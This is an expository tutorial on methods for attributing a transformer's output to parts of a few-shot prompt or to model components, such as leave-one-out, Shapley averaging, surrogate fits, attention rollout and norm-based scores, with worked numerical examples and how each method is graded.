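# Attention, gradient and causal mediation methods for tracing what drives a transformer's output, tested on few-shot prompts

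## Few-shot prompts, attention heads and the question attribution answers

An attribution method takes one output of a machine learning model, such as the next word from a language model, and scores how much each part of the input, or each part of the model, contributed to it. Researchers use these scores to debug mistakes and look for biases, and some users just want to know which passage of a prompt the model relied on. The models in question are nearly all transformers, a kind of neural network that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*.

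A few-shot prompt shows a model a task through several solved examples and then poses an unsolved one. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, laid down the usual form: some number of contexts with their completions, then one more context for the model to complete, with no update to the model's weights at any point. They typically used between 10 and 100 examples. Three are enough to follow the machinery:

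```
France → Paris
Japan → Tokyo
Egypt → Cairo
Peru →
```

The first three lines are demonstrations, and the unfinished fourth line is the test item. The correct continuation is Lima. The prompt never mentions capitals, so the model has to infer the task from the demonstrations.

### From tokens to an answer

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each country, arrow, capital and line break is one token, the prompt has 14 tokens, and the last is the arrow after Peru. The model looks up each token in a table with one row for every token in its vocabulary. Each row is a long list of numbers, called the token's embedding. In *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), Meta's description of a model small enough to run on consumer hardware, the table has 202,048 rows of 6,656 numbers each.

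From then on the model keeps one vector per position, and every layer changes that vector only by adding to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream: at any depth it equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. A layer adds two things. First its attention heads read from various positions and add what they find. Then a feed-forward block takes the vector at each position and adds a nonlinear function of that vector. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the update in a form that, leaving out some rescaling steps, comes to

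$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_{h} \text{head}_i^{\,l,h} + \text{FFN}_i^{\,l}$$

where $x_i^l$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$ and $h$ runs over the heads in that layer. The feed-forward block treats each position separately. It can turn the vector for Peru into a richer description of Peru, but it cannot bring in anything from the line about Japan. Only attention heads move information between positions.

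After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position (the arrow after Peru) by an unembedding matrix. This gives one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

A single logit means little, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Researchers therefore often use the logit difference, the right answer's logit minus that of a chosen wrong answer. If Lima's logit is 2 above Cairo's, the model gives Lima about seven times the probability of Cairo ($e^2 \approx 7.4$). The choice of wrong answer affects what the difference measures. Lima minus Cairo measures how well the model picks out the right capital, and a high attribution score for a token means that the token helped with that. With Lima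 minus Peru, the difference measures whether the model names a capital or repeats the country. Ferrando and colleagues give another reason for such contrasts: many tokens, some of them nearly synonymous, compete for probability at once, so one token's logit reflects both grammar and meaning, which are hard to separate.

### Inside one attention head

At every position, a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. Queries and keys settle how much each position reads from each other position. Values are the content that it reads. For position $i$ reading from position $j$,

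$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{head}_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors (128 in Muse Glimmer) and $W_O$ is a fourth learned matrix that brings the result back to the size of the residual stream. The first expression is a softmax over positions, so the attention weights $a_{ij}$ are never negative and add up to one. The sums stop at $i$ because the models here are decoder-only, which means that a position can read only from itself and earlier positions.

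Each attention weight is a share of a fixed total, so a token's weight can change when only another token's query-key product changes. Suppose that, for a head at the final arrow, the scaled query-key product is 2 for Paris, Tokyo and Cairo and 0 for the other eleven tokens. Each capital then gets a weight of about 0.22, and each of the others gets 0.03. If Cairo's product rises to 3 and the other products stay the same, Cairo's weight rises to 0.44 and the weights of Paris and Tokyo drop to 0.16.

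The attention pattern is also only half of what the head does. Elhage and colleagues point out that the query and key matrices determine which positions a head reads from, while the value and output matrices separately determine what it copies.

Attention patterns like the one in the arithmetic occur in real models. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) found that the heads in GPT-J with the largest causal effect on few-shot prompts, including country-capital prompts, put most of their attention weight on the answers in the demonstrations. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) identifies two heads that instead carry the country's name to the final position. For the plain sentence "The capital of France is", *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that feed-forward blocks build up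 the vector at "France", and that heads at the last position then attend to it and extract the capital. The word "capital" states the relation in that sentence, whereas in the few-shot version the model has to work it out from Paris, Tokyo and Cairo and what came before each.

Transformer models have hundreds or thousands of attention heads. Gao and Gao (2026) studied three fairly small models in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*: Qwen3-4B, with 1,152 heads (36 layers of 32), Llama-3.2-3B, with 672, and SmolLM3-3B, with 576. Muse Glimmer has 1,664, and GPT-3 already had 9,216 in 2020. Designs have since become more varied, and some layers in newer models replace the standard attention formula with substitutes that need less computation. In *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that 17 of 27 documented releases from 2026 combine two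 or more attention or memory mechanisms. But all 11 of the leading open-weight models they compared still have a path that looks up individual earlier tokens, so the basic picture still applies.

Because layers stack, a position deep in the network can hold information from several words. Suppose a head in an early layer copies something about Japan into the position of Tokyo. A later head at the final arrow that reads from Tokyo then also picks up the information about Japan, even if it gives Japan no weight. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) measured how much this mixing matters across demonstrations in Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google. They let information flow only within each demonstration, from each demonstration's answer to the final position, and from the test item to the final position. On every other connection they substituted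 activations (internal vectors) from a prompt made of random words. If the model processed each demonstration separately and pooled the results at the end, this should have reduced accuracy only slightly. On country-capital prompts, accuracy fell below 60% of the intact model's. Adding back connections between demonstrations restored at least 90% of the intact model's accuracy with ten demonstrations in the prompt. On three of the five tasks, though, the restricted model kept at least 85% of the intact model's accuracy.

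### Which input, and which part of the model

The question "What drove this output?" can mean two things, which people often confuse. Input attribution scores pieces of the prompt, whether tokens, sentences or whole demonstrations. Component attribution scores pieces of the model, such as attention heads or feed-forward blocks. For the example prompt, an input attribution might give Peru the highest score and Tokyo a higher score than Paris. A component attribution might show that one head in layer 20 was mainly responsible for bringing in the country's name. Neither can replace the other, because a head that spreads its attention weight evenly over the three capitals could have a very high score, and that score wouldn't show which demonstration the model could have done without.

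Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that the two kinds (and a third, attribution to training data) use the same techniques and differ mainly in what they score. They seem right about the techniques, but recent work still evaluates the two kinds separately. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), for example, offers one procedure for both and tests it on the standard tasks for each.

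Component attribution does have one advantage. If we treat the last rescaling step as fixed, each logit splits into one term per component. This works because the final residual stream vector is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of every head and feed-forward block at that position, and the unembedding is linear. Gao and Gao checked this on prompts that ask a model to label sentences, and the terms summed to within 0.05 of the model's logit. No head directly contributed more than 0.2, so an answer with a score of 1.3 needed at least seven heads.

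This split leaves out a lot because it doesn't count indirect effects. In the same study, about twenty heads in the middle layers write the class of each demonstration's sentence into the position of its label, where later heads read it. What they write there adds nothing directly to the logits at the final position, but the later heads depend on it. The logits can't be split this simply among the input tokens, because the attention weights and feed-forward blocks depend nonlinearly on everything computed before them.

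Three families of method try to fill these gaps. Attention-based measures treat attention weights as a measure of how much each position contributed. Gradient-based measures differentiate the output with respect to an embedding or internal vector to estimate how much a small change there would affect the answer. Causal measures intervene, for instance by removing a token or overwriting a head's output, and compare the model's new output with the original. Gradients and interventions can address either the input question or the component question. Attention weights don't fit either question cleanly, because each weight belongs to one head and refers to one position, so a fact about a component is easily mistaken for a fact about the input.

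### Why few-shot prompts are a hard case

Researchers developed most input attribution methods on problems where the answer depends on a single item, such as finding the words that made a classifier call a review negative. Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* that a model given a few-shot prompt has to induce a rule from the demonstrations and then apply it to the test item. A method that explains the answer therefore has to track something like learning as well as the final step from question to answer.

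In one of Ye and colleagues' tasks, the demonstrations "aa → aaaa" and "hh → hhhh" fit two rules, adding two letters or doubling their number. The third demonstration, "vvv → vvvvv", fits only the first rule, so the test item "i" should give "iii", not "ii". This third line is called the disambiguating demonstration because it leaves only one reading of the task. Ye and colleagues note that it does this in comparison with another demonstration. On its own, it would also fit a rule such as "always write five letters". The credit therefore belongs at least partly to a pair of lines, but an attribution method normally gives each line its own score.

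It is also unclear which part of a demonstration deserves credit. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the labels in demonstrations for classification and multiple-choice tasks with random ones, and found that performance barely dropped across 12 models, including GPT-3. The demonstrations helped by showing the set of possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format. By that logic, "Japan → Tokyo" might be useful mainly because it shows that answers are names of cities.

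That finding has limits. Gao and Gao used arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", so that a model couldn't have memorised what they meant in the prompt, and swapped the two throughout. In Qwen3-4B, this lowered the score of the originally right answer relative to the wrong one (in effect, the logit difference) by 7.18, enough to reverse the model's choice. The contrast probably arises because models can rely on what they already know when the labels are familiar, but have to use the pairings in the prompt when they aren't. So the correct attribution can differ between two similar-looking prompts, depending on what the model learned in training.

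The country-capital prompt has both problems. Most models already know that Lima is the capital of Peru, and the three demonstrations are largely interchangeable, so removing any one of them would probably not change the answer. Nobody can say in advance which demonstration a good method should pick out. Ye and colleagues therefore built artificial tasks in which one demonstration in each prompt determines the rule.

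## What it means for an input to influence an output, and how attributions are scored

Unless a prompt was built around one decisive demonstration, researchers need a working definition of influence. Nearly all use a counterfactual one, in which a part of the input influenced an output if the output would have been different without that part. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 existing explanation methods all simulate this kind of removal. They trace the idea to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike in every respect but one. In their account, the methods differ in how they remove the part, which model behaviour they measure, and how they turn the measurements into one score per part.

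The simplest method is leave-one-out, also known as input erasure. Let $N$ be the set of all the parts of the prompt and $f(S)$ the measured behaviour, say the probability of the right answer, when only the parts in $S$ are present. Part $i$ then scores

$$\text{LOO}_i = f(N) - f(N \setminus \{i\})$$

Applied to the country-capital prompt, with invented numbers:

```
all three demonstrations:    P(Lima) = 0.90
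without "Japan → Tokyo":     P(Lima) = 0.81, so the Japan line scores 0.09
```

### Ways to remove a piece of text

Deleting part of the input is the obvious way to test its influence, but it can change the meaning of what remains. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a passage which states that John lives in Boston, that Charlie lives in New York, and that "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Without the sentence about Charlie, "he" refers to John. Deletion also moves every later token to an earlier position and can force the tokenizer to split the text differently. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) avoids both of these problems by masking, which leaves the tokens in place and blocks every other position from attending to them. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) shows that masking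 a token in every layer gives exactly the same result as deleting it while all the other tokens keep their positions. Masking can therefore still change the meaning of the remaining text, as in the example about John and Charlie.

A third option is to swap in other text. Replacing "Japan → Tokyo" with "Japan → Asia" keeps the length and format of the prompt but adds evidence for a different task. If the answer changes, the cause could be removing "Tokyo" or adding "Asia". A demonstration could therefore score close to zero under deletion and much higher under a swap.

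The score also depends on which behaviour is measured. Suppose that removing a line from the prompt cuts Lima's probability from 0.8 to 0.4 and Cairo's from 0.1 to 0.05, because the model has become less likely to name any city. Plain leave-one-out gives the line a score of 0.4. Ye and colleagues use a contrastive version that subtracts the score for a wrong answer, which gives 0.35. The logit difference between Lima and Cairo doesn't change, so a score based on it is zero.

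Attribution also requires choosing how large a piece of the input to score, because the scores of single words need not add up to the score of the sentence they form. For this reason, Ye and colleagues compute a demonstration's leave-one-out score by erasing the whole demonstration, input and answer together. For their other methods, they add up the scores of the demonstration's tokens.

### When two demonstrations each suffice

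This example uses a prompt with only the France and Japan lines and assumes that either one is enough for the model to work out the task. The numbers below are in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which, unlike probabilities, have no upper or lower limit.

| Demonstrations in the prompt | Log-odds of Lima | Probability of Lima |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | 0.12 |
| France only | 2 | 0.88 |
| Japan only | 2 | 0.88 |
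| Both | 2 | 0.88 |

Removing either line alone from the full prompt changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives both lines zero, even though together they raise the log-odds by 4. Philosophers call this overdetermination. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses their standard example, in which two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and either rock would have broken it. The paper discusses parts of neural networks, but the same reasoning applies to parts of a prompt. Among other things, it suggests adding causes as well as removing them. Here, adding either line to an empty prompt raises the log-odds by 4, which avoids the zeros but counts the same effect twice.

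Shapley averaging, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, settles on a figure in between. Imagine putting the parts into the calculation one by one in a random order (their places in the prompt stay the same) and noting how much the output changes as each one enters. The Shapley value of a part is its average change over all possible orders. For $d$ parts and a measured behaviour $g$,

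$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[g(S \cup \{i\}) - g(S)\big]$$

In the table, whichever line enters first gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each line enters first in half of the orders, so each gets 2 on average, and the two scores add up to the total effect of 4.

Shapley averaging also scores a disambiguating demonstration differently from leave-one-out, because such a demonstration works only alongside another. Suppose a prompt in Ye and colleagues' letter task has a value of 1 if it contains the "vvv" line and at least one of the other two demonstrations, and 0 otherwise. Leave-one-out gives the "vvv" line a score of 1 and the others 0. Shapley averaging gives the "vvv" line 2/3 and the others 1/6 each, which seems more accurate, since the "vvv" line has no effect by itself.

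Redundancy does occur in realistic prompts. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) gave models cybersecurity questions with six relevant passages each. With Qwen3-32B, the passage ranked highest by one of their methods recovered, on its own, 86% of the accuracy gained from the full context. Removing that passage from the full context lost only 25% of the gain, so the other passages must have carried much of the same information. Exact redundancy is probably rarer than partial overlap. Mueller makes the same point about neural network internals, where each of several causes of an effect usually adds something measurable.

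Leave-one-out can also mislead when there are no duplicates. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which divides credit among AI agents working as a team, describes a case where the reference scores for three agents were 3, 11 and 0, while leave-one-out gave 0, 8 and 0. Leave-one-out misses some of the value that came from the agents working together.

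Computing exact Shapley values requires running the model on every subset of the parts, which means 1,024 runs for ten demonstrations and over a million for twenty. *MaxShapley* (2025) describes this computation as exponential in the number of sources. Sampling only some of the orders in which parts are added reduces the computation but adds noise. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) found leave-one-out a reasonable choice when computation is limited, and Shapley averaging better when accuracy matters more.

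### Fitting a simple model to random removals

A surrogate model is a cheaper way to learn from removals of many parts at once. The researcher removes random subsets of the parts, records the output each time, and fits a simple formula that predicts the output from the list of parts that remained. Write $v_i = 1$ if part $i$ is present and 0 if it isn't. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fit

$$\hat g(v) = b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

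by choosing the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to minimise

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} \big(g(v^{(j)}) - \hat g(v^{(j)})\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

over $m$ random ablations, with $g$ in log-odds. The weight $w_i$ is the attribution score of part $i$. The last term, called a LASSO penalty, pushes most weights to exactly zero. Leaving out the penalty, a small example with two parts A and B is

```
log-odds:  neither kept −2,  only A kept 1,  only B kept −1,  both kept 2
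best fit:  w(A) = 3,  w(B) = 1,  b = −2
```

The fit is perfect here because the two effects are additive. The penalty reduces the number of ablations needed for long prompts. If only $k$ of $d$ parts matter, that number grows roughly as $k \log d$. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give an example with 98 sentences in which 32 ablations were enough.

For the redundant France and Japan lines, the best fit gives each a weight of 2, the same as Shapley averaging, but every prediction is off by 1. The fitted weights diverge from the Shapley values as the number of copies grows. With ten interchangeable demonstrations, any one of them makes a difference only if the other nine are all missing, which random halving almost never produces. The fitted weight of each is then $4/2^9$, or about 0.008, against a Shapley value of 0.4. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected their linear formula to break down when many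 sources contain the same information, and they advise users to check the fit against a few held-out ablations.

One remedy is to add terms for pairs and larger groups of parts, as *ProxySPEX* (2025) does. These terms capture both redundancy, where parts together have less effect than the sum of their separate effects, and synergy, where they have more. *ProxySPEX* found sets of inputs with more influence than those the linear fit found. Another remedy is to change how much each ablation counts in the fit. With one such weighting, Kernel SHAP, the fitted weights are estimates of Shapley values. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' comparison, though, the unweighted fit found sources with more influence than those Kernel SHAP found, especially when there were few ablations.

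### Two ways to grade an attribution

Once a method has produced scores, researchers usually grade them by checking whether they predict what happens when parts of the input disappear. Top-$k$ drop measures how much less likely the model's response $R$ becomes after removal of the $k$ parts with the highest scores:

$$\text{Top-}k\text{ drop} = \log p(R \mid \text{full prompt}) - \log p(R \mid \text{prompt without the top } k)$$

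```
method 1 ranks A first:  removing A takes log p from −0.1 to −0.9, a drop of 0.8
method 2 ranks B first:  removing B takes log p from −0.1 to −0.3, a drop of 0.2
```

Method 1 does better. No method can beat leave-one-out at $k = 1$, since leave-one-out tries removing each part and picks the one with the largest drop. With the redundant France and Japan lines, every method gets a top-1 drop of zero, and the effect appears only at $k = 2$, where the drop is 2.

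The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests all the scores instead of only the highest. It takes $m$ random ablations, predicts the effect of each by adding up the scores $\tau_i$ of the parts that remain, and compares the predictions with the real probabilities $f(v^{(j)})$:

$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big\{f(v^{(j)})\big\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \Big\{\sum_i \tau_i v_i^{(j)}\Big\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big)$$

Here $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two lists put the ablations in the same order.

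```
scores A = 3, B = 1, C = 0;  keeping {A,B}, {A}, {B,C} predicts 4, 3, 1
real p = 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 gives LDS = 1;  real p = 0.8, 0.9, 0.3 gives LDS = 0.5
```

Both grades favour certain methods. Trinh and colleagues point out that top-1 drop nearly repeats the leave-one-out calculation, and that LDS nearly repeats the objective that a surrogate model minimises. A high grade therefore shows that a method is good at predicting the effects of removing parts of the input, but not that removal is the right test of influence.

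### When the model already knows the answer

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Peru and supplies an article about Lima. Most models would answer correctly without the article, so removing it doesn't change the answer and the article scores about zero. The answer is overdetermined because the article and the model's training could each produce it, but we can't remove the training to test what the article would do alone.

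Trinh and colleagues tested how a model's prior knowledge affects attribution by fine-tuning three open models on a collection of cybersecurity texts. Each question came with six passages, three from this collection and three from texts left out of the fine-tuning. They compared four attribution methods before and after fine-tuning. Scores fell for the three methods that use the probability of the response, but hardly changed for the fourth, which uses the model's internal vectors. The rankings of the passages shifted with all four methods. Agreement between the rankings before and after fine-tuning was between 0.34 and 0.56, where 1 means the rankings are identical.

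They also tested whether the scores could reveal which passages the model had already learned, assuming that it must have learned any relevant passage with a low score. The best method sorted 52% of the passages correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and moving the cut-off between high and low scores didn't help. Two of the four methods already included a run with no context, so comparing the scores with such a run may not fix the problem.

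Trinh and colleagues regard the falling scores as a failure, because the knowledge in the passage still supports the answer even if its text no longer matters. Under the counterfactual definition, a low score is correct because the model would have given the same answer without the passage. Either way, a score near zero is ambiguous, since the passage might be irrelevant or redundant with what the model knows. Top-$k$ drop and LDS can't reveal this ambiguity because they also rely on removal. A similar ambiguity arises in few-shot prompts, because a model may default to the right rule even without the disambiguating demonstration.

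### Influence, support and plausibility

The article about Lima supports the answer without having influenced it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call attribution by influence contributive and attribution by support corroborative. An input can also influence an answer without supporting it. If a model misreads a sentence and states something false, a contributive method should point to the misread sentence, while a corroborative method may find nothing, because nothing in the prompt supports the claim. Citations in chatbot answers are usually corroborative. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which measures how well citations hold up when software shortens the source documents, states that its scores measure support and don't test whether the model relied on the source.

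Faithfulness also differs from plausibility. An attribution is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model relied on, and plausible if it matches what a person would have picked out. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) used a dataset in which people had marked the words that explain whether one sentence follows from another. For each of three models, it measured how much the highest-scoring words overlapped with the marked ones, and how often the highest-scoring words preserved the model's prediction better than randomly chosen words did. The correlation between these two measures was below 0.04 in all three models. The test was narrow, with one dataset and models of at most 7 billion parameters, but it is a good reason not to judge an attribution by whether it looks sensible.

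### Prompts unlike anything in training

All of these measures run the model on altered prompts, which raises the out-of-distribution objection. If a researcher deletes half the words in a sentence, the answer may change because the remaining text is strange, not because the missing words mattered. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) questions whether such tests measure the information in the missing tokens or only the model's robustness to unnatural text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) builds the objection into its definition of faithfulness, which requires that the scores predict the effects of interventions to within a set tolerance and that the model was trained on the kind of altered input the interventions produce. Ordinary ablation fails this definition however well it predicts. The objection also applies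 to Shapley averaging, which *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) notes runs the model on combinations of features that it has probably never seen.

The objection is weaker for removing whole demonstrations than for removing single words, because a few-shot prompt with one line missing still looks ordinary, while deleting a word can leave an odd line such as "→ Tokyo".

One reply is to replace text with something the model could plausibly have seen. Covert and colleagues argue that the only approach consistent with the axioms of probability is to average over replacements in proportion to how likely they are given the rest of the input. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) approximates this for text the model wrote itself, such as its reasoning before an answer, by having the model regenerate the passage many times and comparing the outcomes. In decision-making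 tasks, hand-made edits to the reasoning had smaller and less stable effects than this resampling. Resampling doesn't transfer directly to demonstrations, because a user wrote them.

Basu and Chakraborty's reply is to keep the strange inputs but compare them with equally strange ones. Their framework, Intervention-Consistent Explanation (ICE), keeps the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, removes the rest, and computes how much of the prediction survives:

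$$\text{NSR} = \frac{s(\text{kept tokens}) - s(\text{empty input})}{s(\text{full input}) - s(\text{empty input})}$$

where $s$ is the model's score for its prediction. It then does the same for 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. In their worked example, a model rates "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" the score is 0.72, and with no input it is 0.50, so NSR is 0.22/0.28, or 0.79. If that beats 46 of the 50 random sets, the win rate is 92%. Because the random sets suffer from the same unnatural gaps, damage that any deletion would cause should cancel out.

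It cancels only partly. Basu and Chakraborty repeated the test with a second intervention that replaces the removed text with text from other examples. On the sentence-pair task with Llama-3.2-3B, the win rate of attention-based scores fell from 86.4% under deletion to 42.6% under infilling. Gradient-based scores stayed at about 83% under both, so which method looked better depended on the intervention. On long movie reviews, win rates were usually higher under infilling. Gaps as large as 44 points were rare. Across 21 tests of attention on short texts, the median gap between deletion and infilling was 1.7 points.

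ICE also showed that 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and method did worse than random tokens under deletion. The headline figure of "nearly one-third" makes the problem sound worse than it is, because only two of the 18 had win rates below 40% and several were close to 50%. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both interventions and treating the gap between them as a measure of uncertainty, which seems sensible. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) is somewhat reassuring. Its main test ablated tokens by setting their embeddings to zero, and using padding tokens instead did not change how its own methods ranked against the alternatives on Llama and Qwen models.

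A more practical objection is that leave-one-out on a prompt of $n$ tokens takes $n$ extra runs of the model, which is prohibitive for long documents. Liaw and colleagues proved that far fewer can be enough. They give each token a weight between 0 (fully present) and 1 (fully masked), which makes the output a smooth function of the weights. One backward pass gives the slope for every token. The slope alone predicts only small changes well, so the method estimates the curvature and higher-order terms from derivatives along a few random directions.

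If those higher-order terms shrink fast enough, a condition they call stability, the number of runs needed for an error of about $\varepsilon$ grows as $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$ and doesn't depend on the length of the prompt. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is about 215 times some constant. They also proved that no algorithm with the same kind of access to the model can do better by more than a constant factor. Each run takes more compute than an ordinary one because it also computes derivatives.

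Liaw and colleagues ran a proof of concept on Llama-3.2-1B, using a prompt of 12 passages, one of which held the answer. The terms they measured shrank as the theory requires, though they acknowledge that for 12 passages it may be quicker to remove each in turn. The method reduces the compute needed for leave-one-out but measures the same thing, so two interchangeable demonstrations would still both score zero. It also relies on half-masked tokens, which do not occur in ordinary training, and Liaw and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on how to implement them.

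## Attention weights as a measure of influence

Unlike leave-one-out, attention weights need no extra runs, because the model computes them anyway. They also look like an attribution, since each weight is a share of a fixed total. Researchers have long drawn these weights as heat maps over a text and taken the darkest words as the reasons for the model's answer. When Jain and Wallace (2019) wrote *Attention is not Explanation*, they knew of no earlier work that had formally tested this reading.

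### From one head's weights to attention rollout

The simplest score for token $j$ is $a_{Tj}$, the weight that one head at the final position $T$ gives it. A demonstration's score is the sum over its tokens. But a model with a thousand heads has a thousand such scores for every token, so a common shortcut is to average them over all $H$ heads in all $L$ layers:

$$\text{Avg}_j = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} a^{l,h}_{Tj}$$

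This average gives every head equal weight, which can be corrected by learning a weight for each head. It also treats the vector at position $j$ as if it contained information only about token $j$. If the vector at the position of "Tokyo" also contains information about Japan, the average still attributes all of its influence to "Tokyo".

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured how much this mixing matters. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural, then replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The rank correlation between the attention weights and these changes was 0.69 in the first layer, between −0.11 and 0.20 in layers two to five, and 0.29 in the last layer.

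Their first remedy, attention rollout, traces the weights back through the layers. It averages the heads within each layer to get a matrix $\bar A^l$, mixes in the identity matrix $I$ to stand for the residual stream, and multiplies the layers together:

$$\hat A^{l} = 0.5\,\bar A^{l} + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \hat A^{L}\hat A^{L-1}\cdots \hat A^{1}$$

The score of token $j$ is $R_{Tj}$. To get it, rollout multiplies the weights along each path from the final position back to token $j$ and adds up the paths. With three tokens and two layers, it works like this:

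```
layer 1:  Tokyo reads 0.8 from Japan and 0.2 from itself; the others read only themselves
layer 2:  the arrow reads 0.8 from Tokyo and 0.2 from itself
rollout at the arrow:  Japan 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16;  Tokyo 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24;  arrow 0.60
```

The weights in layer 2 alone would give Japan nothing.

Their second remedy, attention flow, treats the same weights as the capacities of pipes. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. A token's score is the most that all the paths to it can carry together. In the example, Japan and Tokyo each score 0.4 and the arrow scores 0.6. The scores add up to more than one because flow computes each token's maximum separately.

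In the last layer of the verb model, rollout had a correlation of 0.71 with the placeholder test and flow had 0.70, compared with 0.29 for raw weights. Abnar and Zuidema found a smaller advantage on DistilBERT, a larger pre-trained model. When it classified the sentiment of film reviews, no version of attention had a correlation above 0.14 with gradients.

Flow is also very slow. For $n$ tokens and $d$ layers, rollout takes on the order of $dn^2$ steps and flow takes on the order of $d^2n^4$. With 30 layers and 1,000 tokens, that is about 30 million steps for rollout and 900 trillion for flow. *AtMan* (2023), which proposes a rival method based on perturbing attention, rules out flow for large language models because of the computation it requires.

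### Counting what a head reads

Rollout assumes that a weight of 0.8 moves four times as much information as a weight of 0.2. But a head's output is a sum of vectors $a_{ij}v_jW_O$, and a large weight on a very short vector adds little. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore score each position by the length, or norm, of its weighted vector:

$$\text{Norm}_{ij} = \|a_{ij}\,v_jW_O\| = a_{ij}\,\|v_jW_O\|$$

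The score is the attention weight multiplied by the length of the vector it applies to. A weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.1 scores 0.08, while a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 2 scores 0.4. The score for a whole layer is the length of the sum of the heads' weighted vectors, so vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out.

Earlier researchers had noticed that many heads in BERT, a model that reads text in both directions, give very large weights to the separator token at the end of a passage. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the larger the weight on the separator, the shorter its vector tended to be (rank correlation −0.69), so the separator contributed little. Rarer words, which are likely to be more informative, tended to have longer vectors (0.75), whereas attention weights hardly varied with word frequency (0.06).

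They also used both measures to work out which German word a translation model drew on for each English word. In the best layer, the alignment error rate was 29.8% when they picked the word with the highest weight and 25.0% when they picked the one with the longest weighted vector. Because they scored these choices against reference alignments, this is closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness.

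Length ignores direction, however. Suppose three positions add these vectors to the output at some position:

```
A adds (3, 1),  B adds (0, 3),  C adds (0, −3);   output = (3, 1)
lengths:  A 3.2,  B 3.0,  C 3.0
```

B and C cancel exactly, yet their lengths put them almost level with A. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, address this with a method called ALTI. It starts by writing the vector $y_i$ that leaves an attention block as a sum of one vector $T_{ij}$ per position, plus a constant. The vector for position $i$ itself includes what the residual stream carries over, so ALTI doesn't need rollout's assumption that attention and the residual stream matter equally. It then scores each position by how close its vector is to the total:

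$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - T_{ij}\|_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - T_{ik}\|_1\big)}$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. ALTI uses it instead of Euclidean length because a few entries in transformer vectors are extremely large, and squaring them would let them dominate. Finally, ALTI multiplies the layers' scores together, as in rollout.

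In the example, $\|y\|_1$ is 4. A is at distance 0 from the output, B at distance 5 and C at distance 7, so A gets all the credit. That seems right for B and C together, since they cancel out. But removing B alone would change the output to (3, −2), so leave-one-out at this position would count B as influential. ALTI measures how much each vector resembles the result, which can differ from the effect of removing it.

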